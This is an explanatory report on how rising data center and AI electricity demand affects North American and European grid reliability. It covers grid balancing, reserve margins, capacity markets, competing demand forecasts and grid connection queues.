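# Data Center Electricity Demand and the Reliability of Power Grids

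## How a power grid is kept in balance and who is responsible for it

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Most data centers take their electricity from the same grid as homes, factories and hospitals. The grid consists of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines that deliver it to customers. Forecasts of growth in North American electricity demand are the highest in two decades. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) attributes most of the growth expected over the next ten years to new data centers for AI and other digital services. Parts of Europe face a similar rise. Forecasters,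 grid operators, regulators and AI companies disagree about how large the new demand will be and whether grids can meet it.

### Power and energy

Engineers call anything that draws electricity from the grid a load, and use the same word for the amount it draws. They measure load in units of power, the rate of use at one moment. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW continuously for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, puts new large sites at 500 MW to 1.5 GW each, so 1 GW is a realistic size.

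Utilities have to build the grid for its peak, the few hours a year when load is highest, so a forecast of energy use in terawatt-hours is little help in judging reliability. If the 1 GW site shuts down for the 50 hours of highest load, its yearly energy use falls by about 0.6%, but the load at the peak falls by the full gigawatt.

### Frequency and voltage

Grids store little electricity, so power plants must always produce roughly as much as customers are using. Frequency, the number of times the current alternates each second, shows how closely the two match. It is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, and it depends on how fast the generators spin. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) likens a grid to a single machine in which all the generators turn in step. If customers draw more than the plants supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation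 and they slow down, while a drop in demand makes them speed up.

North America has four large power grids, called interconnections: the East, the West, Texas and Quebec. Frequency is practically the same throughout each one, so the sudden loss of a power plant or a large load in Virginia also changes the frequency in Minnesota.

Power grids routinely lose generators, and they recover in stages. For the first seconds, the momentum of the remaining generators slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which work much like cruise control in a car, then raise the plants' output and stop the fall, usually within a minute. Control rooms return frequency to 60 hertz over the next one to ten minutes by sending new output targets to power plants, and then line up fresh reserves for the next failure. If frequency keeps falling, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds to prevent a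 larger failure. In a petition to its federal overseer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), NERC (2019) warned that a failure to hold frequency can trip power plants off the grid to protect them from damage, and each plant lost deepens the imbalance.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Unlike frequency, it varies from place to place. When a tree touches a transmission line, the short circuit, or fault, pulls voltage down across the surrounding area until breakers isolate the line, typically in a fraction of a second. Most equipment tolerates a dip that short, but a longer or deeper one stops motors and computers. Sustained low voltage can black out a whole region, and voltage that is too high damages equipment.

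### Two ways for a grid to fail

The first kind of failure is a lack of supply. NERC defines adequacy as the ability to meet customers' total demand at all times, allowing for the outages that planners can reasonably expect. Shortages tend to come on extreme days, often with hours of warning, and operators respond in steps. NERC lists public appeals to save power, cuts to customers who have agreed to them by contract, and a slight lowering of voltage. As a last step, operators use rotating blackouts, usually cutting power to each group of neighborhoods for 20 to 30 minutes before moving to the next.

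The second kind is a loss of stability. NERC uses the broader term "operating reliability" for the ability to withstand sudden disturbances. A fault or an unexpected loss of equipment upsets frequency or voltage, protective devices disconnect more equipment, and the disturbance may spread before operators can act. This can happen even when demand is low and power plants are idle.

Data centers affect both whether the grid has enough power at peak demand and whether it stays stable through sudden disturbances. They add to the peak, and they can also disconnect all at once. About 3,000 MW of data center load did so in northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. A smaller event had occurred in northern Virginia in 2024. New power plants can help meet peak demand, but they do not keep data centers connected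 through a voltage dip, which better electronics can help do. Much public argument about data centers and the grid does not distinguish between these two problems.

NERC attributes 80% of customer interruptions to local distribution lines, so neither kind accounts for most of the outages people experience.

### Reserve margin and the one-in-ten target

Plants break down and forecasts miss, so planners want more capacity than the expected peak. The reserve margin is that surplus as a share of the peak:

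reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A region with a 100 GW peak and 115 GW of capacity has a margin of 15%. To choose the margin, planners simulate a future year many times with different weather and breakdowns, and count the days on which supply falls short. The average count is the loss-of-load expectation. The usual target in North America is 0.1 day a year, or one day in ten years. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) required planners in one region of the mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes to use that criterion in their yearly studies.

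The same target yields different margins by region. NERC's tables list 13.75% for ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, and between 18.6% and 26.3%, depending on the year, for PJM, which operates the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Because plants, weather and accounting rules differ, comparing margins between regions is mostly uninformative, and the important question is whether each region meets its own.

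The target also ignores the size and length of a shortfall. A day when a region runs 50 MW short for one hour counts the same as a day when it runs 10 GW short from dawn to midnight. NERC therefore now also estimates unserved energy, which is the electricity customers would want but not get. Australia bases its planning target on unserved energy and allows a shortfall of 0.002% of yearly demand.

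### How a capacity market works

A plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons may earn too little from selling energy to stay open, yet the reserve margin depends on it. A capacity market pays such plants for being available. FERC describes PJM's capacity market as an auction meant to take place three years before the capacity is needed. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need, then accepts offers from the cheapest upward. The offers come from plant owners and from customers willing to cut their load on request. All winning bidders receive the same clearing price, except where limited transmission causes local differences. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on. PJM also discounts each plant's capacity for the chance that it will be unavailable when needed, so a 100 MW solar farm counts for far less than 100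 MW. The discounted figure is called unforced capacity.

In its July 2026 auction for the year beginning in June 2028, PJM (2026) secured 149,182 MW of unforced capacity, including the supply of utilities that arrange their own. That was 6,831 MW less than the requirement. The price reached the cap, which the trade publication Utility Dive gave as $325 per megawatt per day. At that rate, 1,000 MW of unforced capacity earns about $119 million a year. The high price drew only about 525 MW of new supply, some of it from upgrades to existing plants. PJM projects a reserve margin of 14.7%, against a target of about 20%, and expects to miss the one-in-ten standard unless it finds more supply or the load turns out lower. MyChesCo's *PJM Capacity Auction Leaves 6,831-MW Reliability Gap* pointed out that thinner reserves do not necessarily mean the region will run out of power.

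Many regions have no capacity market. In Texas, plants earn money mainly by selling energy, at prices that can climb very high when supply is tight. In much of the Southeast, utilities own the plants and recover the cost from customers under state supervision.

### Who is responsible

No single body in the United States decides whether a grid can serve a new data center. In northern Virginia, for example, the local utility owns the wires, studies the request and builds the connection, while the state's utility commission sets the rates it may charge. PJM balances supply and load from minute to minute, plans the regional transmission grid and runs the capacity auction, but owns no power plants or lines. FERC regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission, so PJM cannot change its market rules without FERC's consent. NERC's reliability standards apply across the whole system.

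What FERC approves depends a good deal on what grid operators choose to propose. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved a fast track for up to ten large power plant projects a year to connect to PJM's grid. Critics said that ten was too few and proposed alternatives. FERC answered that it had to decide only whether PJM's plan was "just and reasonable", and did not have to consider whether another plan would be better. States also have leverage, because a project qualifies only if state authorities commit to supporting a faster decision on its site.

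Texas is the exception because its grid is a separate interconnection that trades little power with other states. FERC therefore has almost no authority over ERCOT's market, and the state legislature and utility commission make the rules. NERC's standards still apply.

Responsibility for how data centers themselves behave is less settled. NERC has issued its most serious level of alert about them, calling for what it terms essential actions. According to EEPower, the alert went to transmission owners, planners and grid operators, not to the data centers. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals on computational load (NERC's term for data centers and cryptocurrency mines) in November 2026. In an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order large loads to switch to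 their backup generators, according to Skinner in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*.

In the European Union, national transmission companies keep electricity supply and demand in balance. Their association, ENTSO-E, is the nearest counterpart to NERC. It drafts common technical rules, which the European Commission turns into law, and publishes a yearly assessment of adequacy. ENTSO-E cannot enforce the rules, so national regulators do. An EU agency, ACER, coordinates those regulators and reviews ENTSO-E's work.

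### Inside a data center

A data center receives power from the transmission grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down in stages to around 400 volts, and power supplies in the server racks convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the chips use. The CIGRE US National Committee (2025), a society of power engineers, roughly estimates that servers take about 60% of a site's power, storage and networking about 5% each, and cooling 5% to 30%. In figures that Meier and colleagues collected, the average site uses another 0.56 units of energy on cooling and other overhead for every unit that goes into computing. Google reports 0.09 for its own sites.

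Most data centers have an uninterruptible power supply between the grid and the servers, which switches to batteries when the voltage moves too far from its normal level. The batteries last one or two minutes at the largest sites and ten to fifteen at sites that serve banks. They only need to last until backup generators, usually diesel, start up. The generators then typically run for at least 20 to 30 minutes. If a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second triggers the switch to generators, the site can therefore stop drawing power from the grid for half an hour.

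The voltage at which a data center disconnects from the grid depends on its design. Manufacturers build most of the equipment to an industry curve that shows which voltages a computer can withstand and for how long. The curve is meant to protect computers and does not account for grid reliability. Owners often keep their exact settings confidential, so a grid operator may not know in advance at what voltage several hundred megawatts of demand will disconnect. Cooling is another weak point because its fans and pumps run on electronic drives with separate settings, and if the cooling stops, the servers have to stop too.

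### Training, inference and cloud computing

Ordinary cloud computing serves many customers running unrelated jobs, so the rises and falls in the jobs' power use largely cancel out. In an analysis that Meier and colleagues reproduce, ERCOT found that power use at cloud computing sites roughly follows the daily pattern of demand on the whole system, while sites that mainly store data use a nearly constant amount of power.

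Training an AI model is a single job spread over thousands of chips that work in step. The chips process a batch of data, measure the error, work backward through the model to trace its causes, and adjust the model. Power use across the whole cluster rises in the first and third steps and falls in the other two, and the cycle repeats throughout training. The job needs every machine running, so one failure halts it. A halt can cut the active load by 30% to 50% almost instantly, and this can happen tens of times a day. If the frequency of the power swings matches a natural frequency of the grid or of a nearby generator's shaft, the oscillations can build up and damage equipment. Training can be interrupted, however, because the software saves its progress at intervals. An operator can pause a run and lose only the work since the last save, so many training sites leave out battery backup for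 their servers.

Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Power use is low between requests and jumps when they arrive, sometimes by 80% or 90% in under a second. Meier and colleagues still rank inference as less variable than training. Both can be true if the largest jumps occur in individual servers, whose bursts partly offset one another across a site. The report warns that many racks together can produce a different pattern from one rack. Owners rarely disclose their meter data, so outsiders know more about the power use of chips than of whole sites. Inference is also harder to pause than training, because someone is usually waiting for the answer.

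### The questions in dispute

Arguments about data centers and the grid involve four questions. Will supply fall short of demand, and if so where, when and by how much? If power or grid equipment becomes scarce, do hospitals and households face outages, higher bills or longer waits for a connection? Does electricity supply limit the growth of AI, or do companies get around the limit at a price they are willing to pay? Which policies reduce the risks, what do they cost, and who bears that cost?

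## Forecasts of how much electricity data centers will use

Whether supply will fall short depends partly on how much electricity data centers will use, and even their current use is an estimate. Meter readings for individual sites are rarely public, so national totals come from models. According to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, did not separate data center servers from other commercial computers in its long-term outlook until 2026.

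Forecasters use three methods to work around the missing readings of data centers' electricity use. They can count chips and multiply by the power each one draws, add up the demand that utilities expect, or list building projects and set out scenarios for how many will open. Most published forecasts combine these methods but usually rely mainly on one.

### Counting chips

The chip method needs four numbers: how many AI chips (accelerators) are running, how much power each draws along with its share of the server around it, how much the building adds for cooling and electrical losses, and how heavily the chips are in use over the year. For a million accelerators at 1.4 kW each, with 20% extra for the building and 80% average use, the calculation runs:

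1,000,000 × 1.4 kW = 1.4 GW

1.4 GW × 1.2 = 1.68 GW

1.68 GW × 80% × 8,760 hours ≈ 11.8 TWh a year

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so modest errors in the same direction can produce a large error in the total. Suppose the true figures are 1.2 million chips, 1.68 kW per chip and 96% average use, each 20% higher than before. The total is then 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73 times as large, or about 20.3 TWh. If all three inputs are 20% lower, the total falls by almost half, to 6 TWh.

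Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, applied this method to the whole country for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center. They estimate how many AI servers are running each year from market research firms' shipment data, assuming that each server runs for five years. This gives 4.2 million servers with accelerators in 2024 and nearly 19 million in 2030. They then add the electricity used by ordinary servers, storage, networking and cooling. Their central forecast is 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024, which would raise data centers' share of US electricity from 4.7% to 11.8%.

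How busy the servers are is among the least certain inputs. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

They assume that training servers work at 80% of their capacity on average, but that inference servers, which answer users' requests, reach only 20% by 2030 because owners install enough of them for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power in the central forecast. If a working server draws its full rated power (a simplification), an inference server averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of its rating. With utilization and idle power both at 30%, it averages 51% and uses 42% more energy. In the full model, these two changes raise the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

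The evidence on idle power is limited. The 20% figure comes from measurements at another national laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker agreed with it. Other industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of rated power where companies keep servers ready to respond quickly. The published scenarios assume at most 30%, so the report's upper bound of 843 TWh does not account for idle power as high as those experts described.

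Forecasts of chip shipments are also uncertain. Between editions of the same market data, forecasts of how many accelerators would ship in 2030 fell by as much as half, while revenue forecasts rose, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Updating the count but not the wattage per chip would have wrongly lowered the electricity forecast. Smith and colleagues avoid this by treating future high-end chips as multiples of one current Nvidia model, since power grows with the area of silicon. They also assign all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, to the United States because they had no data on how to divide them by location, though Google runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe.

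### Adding up what utilities expect

Grid planners start with forecasts from utilities because they need to know where and when load will arrive, and they can't get that from a national chip count. A utility first projects ordinary demand from population, weather, the economy and the efficiency of appliances. It then adds large new customers individually, using their requests and contracts. The regional grid operator reviews these additions, may reduce or delay them, and combines the local forecasts into a forecast of the region's peak demand. NERC collects the results from every region.

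In its 2025 assessment, NERC forecast that summer peak demand across the United States and Canada would grow by 224 GW over ten years. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* gives the increase as 24%. In 2025, PJM forecast that its peak would grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the growth.

The method's accuracy depends on what customers tell the utility. A developer states how much power it wants and when, but may have told other utilities the same thing about the same project. Developers also tend to ask for more than they will draw, because adding capacity later is slow. Utilities have some reason to accept large figures, since many earn a regulated return on what they build and are blamed for outages.

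ERCOT's 2025 forecast shows how much a planner's skepticism can change the result. The utilities' figures added up to a peak of 218 GW in 2031, about two and a half times the Texas record at the time. ERCOT lowered that to about 145 GW by assuming that projects would run late and that data centers would draw about half the power they requested, as existing sites did.

### Building scenarios

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities, bases its forecasts on construction projects. It sorts each state's data center capacity into operating, under construction and only announced, then makes low, medium and high assumptions about how much will open by 2030. In the low scenario, according to the American Public Power Association, most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are fully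 running by then.

EPRI's projections of data center electricity use in 2030 range from 380 to 790 TWh, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. The highest projection is about twice the lowest, which is a wide spread for a date only four years away. The spread mostly reflects uncertainty about which projects will open and how fast they will fill with servers. EPRI advises planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline rather than a forecast of peak load in the next few years.

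The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, builds its scenarios from a chip count, a method Smith and colleagues describe as broadly the same as theirs. In the spring of 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November, the 2030 projection was roughly 1,000 TWh in the scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency has also modeled a high case, in which use triples between 2024 and 2030, and a case in which AI companies struggle to earn back their investment.

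Delays at twenty or thirty large AI sites would noticeably change the world total. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's outlook counts 93 such sites, with about 50 GW of projected capacity. At full power all year they would use 438 TWh, compared with the growth of about 515 TWh that the IEA expects worldwide from 2025 to 2030. Their actual use would be lower, because no site runs at full power all year.

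### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Area | Main method | Starting point | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, updated November 2026 | World | Chip shipments and scenarios | 485 TWh in 2025 | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | Chip shipments | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) |
| EPRI | United States | Projects and scenarios | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | 380–790 TWh in 2030 |
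| NERC, 2025 assessment | United States and Canada, all customers | Utilities' forecasts | 2025 summer peak | 224 GW higher in ten years |
| PJM, 2025 forecast | 13 states and Washington, D.C., all customers | Regional model plus utilities' large loads | 2024 summer peak | 32 GW higher in 2030, with 30 GW from data centers |
| ERCOT, 2025 forecast | Most of Texas, all customers | Utilities' forecasts | Record peak of about 85 GW | 218 GW in 2031 before discounts, about 145 GW after |

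The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. The IEA's figure covers the world, and NERC's covers all types of electricity customers. EPRI includes cryptocurrency mines in its capacity figures, but Smith and colleagues do not.

Forecasts in gigawatts are harder to compare, because forecasters use the unit for different quantities. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh for the year, which is an average load of 74 GW. They also give 148 GW for the same data centers, which is the connection capacity the sites would request, based on an estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average. In slides on its forecast, EPRI (2026) pairs its high scenario with 94 GW, which is close to that scenario's average load. Someone who compared 148 GW with 94 GW would wrongly conclude that Smith and colleagues expect far more demand than EPRI's high scenario,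 when they expect about 18% less energy use.

A data center's load at the hour of the regional peak is between its average load and its connection capacity, depending on how full the buildings are, how hot the day is and whether the site has agreed to cut back. Planners will order too many power plants if they assume that data centers draw their full connection capacity at that hour, and may order too few if they use the yearly average.

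Forecasts differ even when they use the same units. Early in 2025, the IEA expected US data centers to use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues used a similar method with newer shipment data and forecast 50% more, a difference of more than 200 TWh. They attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments.

The discrepancy is larger between the chip count and the utilities' totals. Smith and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of data center use in 2030 from NERC's forecast of total US electricity use that year. The result implied that all other uses would grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers would account for only a third of all growth. NERC, however, attributes most of the growth in its forecast to data centers.

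Growth of 24% in six years would mean that electricity use by homes, shops, factories and cars rises by about 3.7% a year. According to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, total US consumption, including data centers, will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the pace of the past decade. New factories and electric vehicles might explain part of the difference, but it seems likelier that the utilities' forecasts include much more data center load than the chips on order could consume. If so, the sum of utility forecasts is a poor guide to national energy use, though individual forecasts may still be right for northern Virginia or Dallas.

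### The record of past forecasts

*Dig more coal, the PCs are coming*, a 1999 *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and projected that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the estimate for the internet was roughly eight times too high. One reason was that Huber and Mills had assumed about 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its peripherals, several times what most machines drew.

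A more careful forecast was also inaccurate. The US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress in 2007 that data centers' electricity use could nearly double in five years if trends continued, but Koomey found in 2011 that use had grown by only about 36% from 2005 to 2010. The recession had cut purchases of servers, and virtualization, which lets one machine do the work of several, had reduced the need for them.

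Data centers' electricity demand barely grew through most of the 2010s. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the amount of computing in the world's data centers rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose about 6%. Companies were closing half-empty server rooms and renting space in large cloud sites, which kept machines busier and used less electricity for cooling. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that US use would stay nearly flat to 2020, at around 70 TWh a year.

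US data center electricity use then rose sharply. Estimates that Smith and colleagues collected from several organizations put it at 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 150 to 200 TWh by 2023. The savings from moving to the cloud were running out just as companies began to buy accelerators in bulk. People who had ridiculed the 1999 forecasts had good reason in 2016 to expect flat demand, but they were wrong.

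Forecasts made since the AI boom began have a short but decent record so far. Data centers' worldwide electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, which the IEA reports matched its projection. In the United States, the newest estimate for 2024 falls at the low end of the range that Berkeley Lab published that year. However, analysts check these forecasts against estimates of past use that also come from models and can be revised. For 2023, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh, from Berkeley Lab's earlier report, while the growth rate in the lab's new edition implies about 168 TWh.

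The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes the 7% figure to the IEA and adds that the agency had expected only about 6% by 2026. The claim is hard to reconcile with other figures, since 7% of US electricity is around 290 TWh, which would be 60% of the IEA's world total for data centers in 2025. Smith and colleagues expected growth of 22% in 2025, which gives about 234 TWh, or a little under 6% of US electricity. Their figure is safer to use because its method is documented.

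Actual demand is an imperfect test of a forecast, because data centers can use less electricity than forecast when the grid is too slow to supply them, even if companies wanted more. Texas may become an example. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) cites the consultancy Ascend Analytics, which expects that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection there will lack matching generation by 2030. If the Texas peak then stays far below 218 GW, we still won't know how much electricity data center companies would have bought.

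### Revisions in 2026

Most of the headline forecasts went up in 2026. In April 2025 the IEA forecast that data centers worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Its November outlook raised that figure by about 6%, which is small compared with the uncertainty and may partly be rounding. EPRI raised its range for 2030 by much more, about 60%, and attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects announced and under construction. The lowest scenario in its new report is about 380 TWh in 2030, nearly as high as the highest in its 2024 report, which was about 403 TWh according to Energy Central's summary.

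However, companies announce data centers faster than they build them, and EPRI's method counts announcements almost immediately. The forecast based on counting chips has been steadier. Smith and colleagues now expect data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the range Berkeley Lab gave in 2024.

Downward revisions mostly reflect changes in timing and cuts to forecasts of chip shipments. Utility Dive reports that NERC found delays in connecting data centers make demand harder to forecast. NERC's outlook for the summer of 2026 listed no region at high risk. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) cites analysts who called this a reprieve because they expect the data center load to arrive by 2030. A project that opens two years late lowers next summer's peak but leaves demand at the end of the decade almost unchanged.

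### Reasons the forecasts may be too high

Critics of high forecasts point first to efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. It calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers consume. In the 2010s, computing grew several times over with hardly any more electricity.

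The main forecasts are based on the number of chips, not the number of tasks. A new accelerator that does ten times as much work per kilowatt-hour still draws its full power while it is busy. Efficiency lowers electricity use only if customers want fewer chips as a result, and so far they have wanted more. Economists call it a rebound when a cheaper service attracts more use, which cancels some or all of the saving. If the energy per task falls by 90%, total electricity use stays level when people run ten times as many tasks and rises if they run more. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. Combined with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that would mean about fifteen times as much work, though the real figure is uncertain because the mix of tasks is also changing.

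The savings of the 2010s will also be hard to repeat. Much of them came from better buildings and from running servers closer to capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that a site for AI equipment now uses only about 0.145 units of energy on cooling and losses for each unit that goes into computing. Eliminating that overhead would save less than 13% of the site's electricity. Better chips can still help, but slowly. EPRI's Tom Wilson told E&E News (*Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*) that data centers would have to adopt even a much more efficient server very quickly for it to make much difference through 2028.

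Double counting can inflate forecasts based on connection requests, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same gigawatt. The estimate of 649 TWh by Smith and colleagues avoids this problem because it is based on chips, each of which can be installed only once. Duplicate requests therefore cannot account for the whole boom. However, the gap between this estimate and NERC's totals suggests that double counting does inflate the utilities' figures, perhaps substantially.

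The possibility of a fall in investment is the best reason to doubt the central forecasts. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. This is more than the companies can pay from their own funds, so construction now depends on lenders and shareholders who may change their minds. The slump after 2008 visibly affected data centers' electricity use, even though far less money was invested in them then.

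In response, companies can point to reports from major AI providers that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over about a year. Servers already bought will probably keep running for years, whatever happens to share prices. Smith and colleagues project that demand would still reach 578 TWh in 2030, three times the 2024 level, if a mild slowdown left 15% fewer chips than expected. But they state that they did not model large shifts in the market. Their lower bound of 521 TWh combines fewer chips, shorter lifetimes and lighter use, and a crash in orders could push demand well below it.

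### Reasons the forecasts may be too low

Forecasts could be too low if people start using AI in ways that need far more computing. The IEA estimates that video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, calling the model repeatedly. A few such requests a day could use more energy than all of an office worker's ordinary queries.

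Agents may also change when servers are busy. Smith and colleagues assume low utilization for inference because demand falls while people sleep. Agents can run unattended all night, which could raise average utilization well above 20% and make existing machines consume more electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate that inference already accounts for about 65% of the power that AI servers draw and will account for about 80% in 2030, so errors in assumptions about inference affect the forecast more than errors about training. The scenario with busier inference servers gives the largest increase of any single scenario they ran.

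Two things limit this argument up to 2030. First, agents need chips, and manufacturers cannot make them arbitrarily fast. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-speed memory that accelerators require to last until at least the end of 2027, so it considers the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Second, servers that work through the night use more energy over the year but do not necessarily add to peak demand. Smith and colleagues leave the required connection capacity unchanged in their high-inference scenario because the equipment is the same. More night-time use burns more fuel and raises emissions, but meeting demand on a hot afternoon may be no harder than before.

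After 2030 these limits loosen. Manufacturers will have had time to build new memory and turbine factories, and the IEA says electricity use could exceed its present projections. Evidence for those years is scarce. Smith and colleagues note that even shipment forecasts become especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that product orders cover. NERC's figure of 224 GW is for a summer ten years away, and utilities have to decide on power plants and transmission lines for that summer well before anyone has ordered the chips.

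## Requests to connect to the grid, and how many become real demand

For the years after 2030, utilities have little information about demand except the list of customers that have asked for power. In Texas, requests on that list, called an interconnection queue, totaled about 474 GW by August 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is more than five times the record peak demand on the state's grid, and developers will not build most of it. To estimate how much they will build, a planner has to know what each customer did to get on the list, which can range from making an inquiry to signing a twelve-year contract.

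### From inquiry to full power

AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers electricity in central Ohio and other parts of the state, publishes its procedure in unusual detail. Under its *Data Center Tariff* (a tariff is a utility's official schedule of prices and terms), a company applying for 300 MW in August 2025 first had to own, lease or hold an option on a specific site. It also had to state how much power it wanted and how quickly its load would grow, and pay $100,000 for a study.

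Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid. They remove each line and transformer in turn, then pairs of them in sequence, to see whether the remaining equipment would overload or voltage would drop too far. The utility aims to finish this within 60 days. It then offers two contracts. The customer promises in a letter of agreement to repay the cost of local equipment if it cancels. An electric service agreement sets the customer's capacity and minimum payments. The customer has 60 days to sign both and another 30 to post collateral.

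The process up to this point takes about six months, but the wait for transmission lines is much longer. AEP Ohio (2025) told customers in a November 2025 letter that it could not reliably serve any of the 36 sites it had studied until a new high-voltage line from Indiana, or an equivalent project, opened in about late 2031. Sites further back in the central Ohio queue would also need another regional upgrade, which the utility tentatively scheduled for 2033. After connecting, a data center may take up to four years to reach its full contracted capacity, starting at 50% or more. The 300 MW site might therefore reach full power at the end of 2035, ten years after it applied.

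PJM will not invite bids to build the later upgrade until AEP Ohio submits the load, which AEP Ohio does only after customers sign contracts. Customers must therefore commit to years of minimum payments before anyone can tell them when service will start.

A project can also stall just before it connects. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a plan to study large loads in groups, starting with a "Batch Zero". ERCOT (2026) says it is the first grid operator in the country to do this. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until the state had audited the queue. By then, seventeen large loads, mostly data centers, had passed every check except the final approval to switch on. Together they would draw about 6.6 GW after ramping up over roughly five years. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported an estimate by the research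 firm BloombergNEF that the pause could delay 49.8 GW. ERCOT aims to file its audit report by December 10 and has said it will miss the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study.

### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants go through a separate queue, which is often slower. In PJM, the average time from application to commercial operation rose from less than two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organization RMI cited in Quartz (2026). Where existing lines have spare capacity, a data center can therefore start drawing power years before a plant that applied on the same day starts producing it.

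A data center can pass every test of the transmission lines and still leave the region short of supply, because connection studies do not necessarily check whether there is enough generation. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, and its engineers assumed there would be enough generation for all 13 GW they studied. New plants have also been late. NERC found that US generating capacity fell short of its projections two years in a row, and Utility Dive reports that NERC blamed connection delays and unexpected retirements.

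A slow queue for connecting generators to the grid probably lengthens the queue for data centers too. If a developer cannot tell which region will have spare power first, it has good reason to apply in several. Each extra application gives engineers another site to study and makes it harder to see where new power plants should go.

A long queue of proposed generators does not ensure enough supply to meet the requested load. ERCOT had 452 GW of proposed generation and 438 GW of requested load in late May 2026, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. But Texas added only about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025. About 35% of the gas plants that applied to a state fund set up to encourage such plants had withdrawn by late 2025, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Developers cited turbine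 shortages as one reason.

Some grid operators and developers try to avoid the problem by pairing a data center with its own power plant. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, now offers a 90-day study for generators that serve a large load at most two substations away. The permission lasts five years, after which the plant needs an ordinary connection, according to Climate Solutions Law. In Ohio, a SoftBank project combines roughly 10 GW of data centers with about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*).

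### How much customers have requested

ERCOT's large-load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By early April 2026 it had passed 410 GW. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes that jump to a large set of requests from one utility, Oncor, so the total can depend heavily on when a single company files. Data centers make up about 90% of the queue. The headline total in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) includes everything from projects with no studies submitted to sites that are already operating.

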